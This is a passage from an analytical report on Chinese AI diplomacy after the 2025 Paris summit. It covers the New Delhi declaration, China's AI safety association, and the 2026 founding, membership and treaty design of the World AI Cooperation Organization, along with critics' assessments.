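Governments at the summit could also join separate texts on work and on military AI. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the first as a call to share the gains from AI fairly, protect workers' rights and prevent bias in hiring. The second supported human oversight in warfare and restrictions on fully autonomous military systems. *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, from the Dutch security institute HCSS, gives its title as the Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems.

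The United States and Britain joined neither the main statement nor the military declaration. China signed the main statement, but it is unknown whether it joined the military declaration. Twenty-six countries supported that declaration, and the article names only six: Bulgaria, Chile, Greece, Italy, Malta and Portugal. Guo mentioned only one "outcome document" the next day, which is a weak sign that China had signed nothing else. China's signature on the main statement does not show support for limits on autonomous weapons, because that statement excludes military uses.

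### New Delhi, a year later

The division over signing ended with the next summit, India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, whose declaration China, the United States and Britain all endorsed. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists all three among 87 countries, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Other totals range from 88 endorsers in Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) to 91 in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), probably because more endorsements came in over time.

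The New Delhi text was easier for Washington to accept. It keeps general support for international cooperation and a multi-stakeholder approach, but drops the terms "inclusive", "sustainable", "human rights" and "United Nations", including those the Americans had reportedly disliked in Paris. It adds a promise to respect "national sovereignty", which suited both Beijing and the Trump administration, and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It is not known whether India chose this wording to persuade the United States to sign.

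Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its 2025 objections to the Paris statement, both of which would have applied at least as strongly to the New Delhi declaration. The declaration is no more specific about global governance, and it does not discuss national security. Its section on security is about making AI systems secure and trustworthy, mainly through voluntary measures by industry. Either the British government had lowered its standards for such documents, or the American position had influenced its decision in Paris more than Downing Street admitted.

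## How was China's part in the summit judged, and what did China do next?

Chinese state media presented the summit as a success for China and for the developing countries whose interests it says it defends. China Daily quoted foreign analysts who expressed similar views, including the Pakistani analyst who praised China's emphasis on national sovereignty. A state newspaper chooses which foreigners to quote, so such articles are good evidence of Beijing's message but not of how developing countries saw Zhang.

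Concordia AI regarded Zhang's rank as a significant step up, but thought the summit had failed to produce concrete safety protocols like those of Bletchley and Seoul. That criticism applies mainly to France, which set the agenda, although China signed the resulting statement.

The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events, described the Chinese government delegation as "quite low-key" despite Zhang's rank. Many Chinese participants felt the summit had moved from safety towards development and innovation. Some expected the argument over safety to cool until scientists had stronger evidence of catastrophic risks. Vance's attack on European regulation shocked some of them, because they had assumed Washington and Brussels agreed on AI safety. A few hoped the quarrel would bring China and the EU closer, but most doubted it.

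Under President Biden, the United States had organised a network of government AI safety institutes. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation saw the network as a way to set common rules for testing models without China. Some Chinese experts feared that China would respond with its own standards and that AI governance would split into blocs.

The Associated Press was more suspicious of China's motives. It described China as trying to shape global rules while controlling AI at home and promoting open models abroad. That view is compatible with the other accounts, since a government may want to influence the rules partly because it fears that others will write them first.

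### Safety at the side events

Chinese researchers said more about AI safety in Paris than Zhang did, at least going by the official summaries of his speech. At one side event, a group of institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, the research network that Fu Ying discussed in Paris. Concordia AI lists eight founding members:

- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University and Tsinghua University
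- three state-backed laboratories, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two government-affiliated think tanks, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development

Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, introduced the association as a network for dialogue with foreign partners. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, talked about the growth of technical safety teams in China.

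The association had impressive members but few visible powers. The newsletter Geopolitechs called it a loose network without a secretariat or executive body. The American and British safety institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, but Geopolitechs thought the association was unlikely to do similar testing soon. Its main job would probably be to represent China in talks with foreign institutes. This structure suggested that no single Chinese institution led on AI safety and that the government had not settled on an approach.

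It was also unclear how much the government supported the association. Its members claimed official backing, but Concordia AI noted that no government representative had publicly endorsed it. State media covered the launch extensively, which makes quiet approval likely. One of the two think tanks works under the industry ministry, which is part of Zhang's portfolio, so he had an obvious chance to mention the association, but neither official summary of his speech refers to it.

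Fu Ying linked the association to concerns about the safety of AI products already in use and about "future AI risks" at a time of "technological explosion". According to the BBC, she also argued that open models give people a better chance to find and solve problems, and Yoshua Bengio replied that openness also makes the technology easier for criminals to misuse. Both points can be true, because outsiders can inspect an open model but its developer cannot recall it after release.

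Two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, made firmer promises than their government did. They signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge from the Seoul summit under which developers agree to define which levels of risk are unacceptable. A third Chinese company, Zhipu AI, had signed in 2024. Geopolitechs reports that the organisers added the new names to the summit's website two days before the opening, without announcing it.

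### From an action plan to a treaty

In July 2025, five months after the Paris summit, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its thirteen points cover safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, according to the Carnegie Endowment essay *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026). The Chinese government called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and referred to the Global Digital Compact, neither of which the official summaries of Zhang's speech had mentioned.

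Li also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), but gave few details. About a year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed its founding treaty in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Cao and Sun's (2026) report on that day's Foreign Ministry briefing, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

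WAICO's membership looks very different from the list of Paris signatories. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* names 37 members from the summer of 2026, of which 16 are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). They include neither India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, nor any EU country, although all 27 signed in Paris. Of the nine founders of the Paris platform for public-interest AI, only Kenya is a member.

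WAICO's treaty covers only civilian AI, as the Paris statement did. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, WAICO is supposed to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, help with capacity-building, coordinate national strategies and technical standards, and encourage open-source development. None of these functions would let it inspect a laboratory or stop the release of a model. He speculates that WAICO could eventually produce binding rules, but it has not yet adopted any.

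The organization's decisions are made by a council of member states and carried out by a secretariat. The council needs two-thirds of its members present and tries to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, so on paper China has no veto. China's influence is more likely to come from hosting the organization and from having more AI technology to offer than most other members.

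The treaty sets out how WAICO will raise money, but its budget is not known. Members will pay annual contributions based on their contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the council approves, and it may earn income from joint projects. Magliveras notes that the council still has to adopt the financial rules. Until it does, it is impossible to tell how much China will pay or how much poorer members will receive.

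WAICO may also start small, because the treaty takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members, two would form a quorum. Magliveras warns that it could begin as little more than a bilateral arrangement if other signatories are slow to ratify. On 6 November 2026, China became the first country to ratify the treaty. Its legislature did so in a one-sentence decision, published in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would keep working to make WAICO operational, according to Cao and Sun.

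The wording of WAICO's treaty is consistent with calling the UN the "main channel". Its members commit to the purposes of the UN Charter and to "convergence" with the UN's work on AI. But WAICO has its own council and budget outside the UN. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance had met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, ten days before the signing. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society paper by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), discusses whether WAICO competes with that process or complements it. Alvin Wang Graylin thinks that China intends to compete, but that WAICO's programme of training and access to computing power is close to the Global Fund for AI that Guterres wants. He recommends that other countries engage with WAICO.

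George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, that WAICO could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. Its signatories include Britain, Japan and India. If Chen is right, the blocs that Chinese experts feared in Paris are already forming, though more around supplies and training than safety tests.

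### Xi in Shanghai, Zhang in Chengdu

Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference on 17 July, the day after the signing. The official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), is much more explicit about risk than the summaries of Zhang's Paris speech. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". He also repeated the complaint about "overstretching" national security that Guo had made the day after the Paris summit. According to the summary, Xi recognised the UN's "important role", which is weaker than "main channel", though one phrase in a summary is thin evidence of a change in policy.

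A leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me", according to Paul Triolo, a contributor to the Asia Society collection. But people close to China's regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, while the leading laboratories treated it mainly as a matter of compliance. He found that loss of human control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. These impressions come from conversations at one conference, but they are a reason not to assume that Xi's words describe what Chinese developers do.

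Xi also made offers that can be checked later. China promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years. It also promised to give 30 countries the use of MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI, and to develop AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

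The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year for the entire developing world. Even if China gave all of them to the other 37 founding members of WAICO, each would get about 27 a year. A seminar place could also mean only a few days of teaching.

Zhang's next major speech on international AI cooperation came on 23 July, at a Chengdu meeting of digital and AI ministers from the Asia-Pacific group APEC. As with the Paris speech, the record is an official Xinhua summary, but this one is more specific. He wanted APEC members to write standards and rules together, cooperate on open-source technology, build digital infrastructure and let data flow in a "secure, orderly, and efficient" way. He also promised technological innovation and new "application scenarios", language he also used on his factory tours.

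The summary of the Chengdu speech does not mention WAICO, which China had launched a week earlier. This may be because Zhang was speaking to APEC members, which include the United States, Japan and other countries that have not joined. Yet he presented part of the same programme when he promised more coordination on "development strategies, governance rules and technical standards". Xi had used almost the same phrase in Shanghai, and it closely matches one of WAICO's functions in the treaty.

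Like the Paris record, the Chengdu summary contains no warning about AI, no sum of money and no deadline, and it does not mention the UN or the Global South. This similarity makes it less likely that one editor's cuts alone made the Paris record bland.

### Is China offering a voice or exporting its rules?

Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, made the main criticism of this diplomacy in his Carnegie essay in May 2026. He argues that China sees AI governance as a way to strengthen state control and wants the rest of the world's rules to resemble its own. China promotes this approach at the UN and in informal groups, which makes it look legitimate, and gains material power as its companies sell infrastructure such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems. The US has made this easier by withdrawing from international bodies that promote online freedom.

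Basu acknowledges that Chinese technology is often cheaper than Western alternatives and that training gives developing countries real opportunities. But he thinks their governments are mostly being pragmatic, buying the products and attending the seminars without accepting the ideas, and that many also see value in human rights safeguards.

In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Michael Caster of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO does not need to replace any existing body to matter. It could train officials and get them used to China's approach, which they would then support in more influential forums. He says China prefers the intergovernmental parts of the Global Digital Compact to the review of the World Summit on the Information Society, in which companies and civil society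 have a larger role. The Paris statement had tied its multi-stakeholder dialogues to that same UN process.

The treaty supports part of this criticism. Only states can join WAICO, and according to SESEC it upholds respect for national sovereignty. The purposes and functions that Magliveras lists include safety, ethics and trustworthiness, but not human rights. China had accepted human rights language in Paris, in a text mostly negotiated by others, but it seems to have put much less emphasis on human rights in an organization it designed itself.

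Other parts of Basu's case are weaker. He writes that China increasingly believes it can control the UN, but offers little evidence. He also warns that Chinese language models might censor political content wherever people use them. This is a fair concern about a service that a Chinese company runs, but less of a concern with open models, which users can run on their own machines and retrain.

China's case rests on access and representation. At the World AI Conference, Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership. Speakers at a host's ceremony are usually polite, so submissions to the UN dialogue in Geneva are better evidence that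 many governments want what China is offering. Graylin and colleagues report that governments emphasized capacity-building in their submissions, while most non-government groups put safety first.

WAICO's membership is the strongest evidence against Basu's claim that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions. He published it eight weeks before the signing, and 38 countries have since become founding members. They include large democracies such as Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa, so membership extends beyond China's authoritarian partners. But his broader claim that China lacks wholesale support still holds. India, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico are not on the list of 37. Joining also commits a country to little so far, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

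There is less evidence of delivery. Basu names two existing AI cooperation centres, one in Shanghai for the BRICS group of emerging economies and one with Laos. China and Zambia also lead a UN Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, whose meeting in New York in May 2026 drew more than 120 representatives, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). Attendance figures do not measure how many people learned to build an AI system or how much computing power a poor country received. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly seems to be a way to group projects that China already ran with individual countries. The evidence so far fits her view better than the idea that WAICO is a powerful rule-making body. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents.

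Open models may be the most useful thing China has provided, since developing countries can already download them without joining anything. That could change, as Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. However, heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to close their models.
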